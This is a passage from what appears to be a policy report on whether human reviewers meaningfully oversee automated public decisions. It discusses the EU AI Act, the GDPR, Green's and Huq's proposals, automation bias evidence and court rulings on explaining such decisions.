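Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead regulates how developers design a system. It applies to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. In this report's terms, the last two abilities are an override and a halt. Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much.

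These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The AI Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it probably would not have covered MiDAS or Robodebt. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit.

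The European Commission also proposed changing Article 22 in November 2025. At present, a lender that wants to use the contract exception may have to explain why automation is necessary if an employee could have made the decision. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even then. The text would also list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting with a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would keep the safeguards, so in practice it would bring EU law closer to the British position, at least for contracts. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change.

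### Can people do the job the law gives them?

All of these laws are based on the assumption that a human reviewer improves decisions or at least makes them fairer. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) tested this assumption on 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input.

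Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. Restrictions on solely automated decisions don't cover most controversial government algorithms, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. An agency can also avoid the restrictions by adding a person who approves everything. Letting people ask for a review afterwards puts the burden on people the system has already harmed, and many won't know how to ask.

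Green argues that giving officials real discretion is not enough either, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. In experiments, people have rejected good advice and accepted bad advice. London police officers checking facial recognition matches judged about three times as many to be correct as actually were. Some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as evidence of meaningful human involvement, but officials may be disagreeing when the algorithm is right.

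Policies on meaningful human input often require an explanation of how the algorithm reached its result, but explanations can backfire. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When the computer recommended the wrong treatment and gave a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

That is one of 12 common assumptions about human oversight that the EDPS considers false or too optimistic. Others are that operators have the authority to disagree, that they know when to step in, and that a human and a machine together do better than either alone. The EDPS gives the example of a Polish program that sorted unemployed people into three groups between 2014 and 2019, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but they had little real power to do so because they had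 too many clients and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

We also can't assume that human reviewers will put fairness first. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. They were no more inclined to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.

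These findings describe different failures. The clinicians could not tell that the recommendation was wrong, and better working conditions might not have changed that. Polish advisers may often have known that a client was in the wrong group but had no time or permission to act. An employment office could fix that by hiring more advisers and protecting those who disagree. The evidence also comes mainly from predictions and recommendations, where a reviewer has no certain answer to check against, unlike a caseworker who can compare a reported wage with a payslip.

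Green's second objection is that oversight rules can make a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of the COMPAS risk score, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing so long as they kept their discretion. Green thinks the court should have asked whether the score was good enough to use at all. Austria's employment service similarly praised its own algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion".

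The human reviewer may also take the blame for failures that managers or developers caused. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while the safety driver was watching a programme on her phone. Investigators criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive, but prosecutors charged only the driver. She did neglect her duty, but anyone watching a machine that rarely needs help will find it hard to stay alert, and Uber knew that when it gave her the job.

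### Proof before adoption

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm for important decisions, that the algorithm suits the task and that any planned human oversight works. The agency would have to publish its evidence and get public approval through a democratic process. If it could not show that people would catch the algorithm's mistakes, it could not use their presence to justify the algorithm. Green does not want agencies to replace human oversight with automated enforcement.

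To apply the first section's calculation, the agency would have to measure how many errors its reviewers correct and how many correct results they spoil, which it could do by giving them old files with known answers. Suppose they receive 500 correct results and 50 wrong ones, fix 30 of the wrong ones and spoil 25 of the correct ones. Those are the rates in the first section's example, so their review would reduce the total number of errors only if the live system was wrong in more than about 7.7% of cases. The agency would learn far more from such a test than from a job description that mentions oversight, but a real test would need more files, and reviewers who did not know which ones were part of it.

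Publishing the method might also have exposed Robodebt's error early. Democratic approval would have been a less certain protection, because ministers wanted Robodebt and people suspected of cheating on benefits rarely have many defenders in a legislature. The requirement to show that a method is lawful would have protected them better.

A demand for proof can also favour existing practice, whatever its quality. The magistrates in Harris County never had to show that they treated similar defendants alike before they started deciding on bail. Green's proposal does include a comparison with human decisions, since he asks for evidence that an algorithm improves them. An agency that took this seriously would also have to measure its staff's performance, and might find that neither option was good enough.

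### A right to a good machine decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examines four possible reasons for a general right to a human decision-maker and finds that none justifies it. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

Accuracy is the most obvious reason for a right to a human decision, but machines sometimes predict better than people, and in those cases the right would lead to more mistakes. A second possible reason is that people should be able to take part in decisions about themselves and receive an explanation. Many human decisions offer little of either, and an official's stated reason may not be the real one. Some people object that a machine treats a person as a member of a group, but officials also generalise from earlier cases. The last reason is harm to others or to society as a whole, which Huq thinks may justify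 limits on particular uses of machines without giving everyone a right to a human.

In statistics, a score is *calibrated* if its predictions match what happens. Among defendants with a 20% predicted risk of missing court, about 20% should miss it. This requirement is useful but weak on its own. If 200 of 1,000 defendants will miss court, a program that gives all 1,000 a risk of 20% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the judge decide whom to release. Huq uses the word more broadly, for a standard that also covers due process, privacy and discrimination and that people could enforce in court.

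His proposal would suit risk scores better than fixed rules. Ruth's program does not estimate a probability, so it cannot be calibrated. She objects to the rule, so a court that tested only the quality of the machine's decision would have no grounds to help her.

The main reply to Huq is that being able to contest a decision has value even when it does not improve accuracy. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), defend contesting decisions partly because it corrects errors and partly because it shows respect for the person affected. Reuben Binns, in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), adds the idea of individual justice, which requires someone to assess each case on its own merits. A program built on generalisations cannot do this, even if its predictions are accurate.

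There is some evidence that people value being heard for its own sake. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) set students a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and others not at all. Those who spoke too late to change the target still thought the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did, though less fair than those who spoke in time did.

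That result should also worry defenders of human review, because an agency could make people feel better about bad decisions by giving them a sympathetic listener with no power, which would be cheaper than fixing the decisions. Feeling fairly treated is therefore not enough to show that a right to contest works. The person also needs a reason she can dispute and a reviewer who can act on her objection.

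European courts have started to require better explanations of automated decisions. In a case about an Austrian customer's credit assessment, the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that people can ask for an understandable account of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. For a fixed-rule program, outsiders may learn more from the code itself. Ferrari Zumbini reports that in September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a social subsidy.

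Neither ruling gives a reviewer more power over the result. If Ruth could read the agency's code, she would find the line that counts wages by the date of payment. She could then argue that the statute means wages earned in a month, and a tribunal that agreed could restore her benefit and tell the agency that its program misapplies the law. If the statute plainly refers to wages received, a human reviewer can listen to her and explain the result, but only the legislature can change that result.
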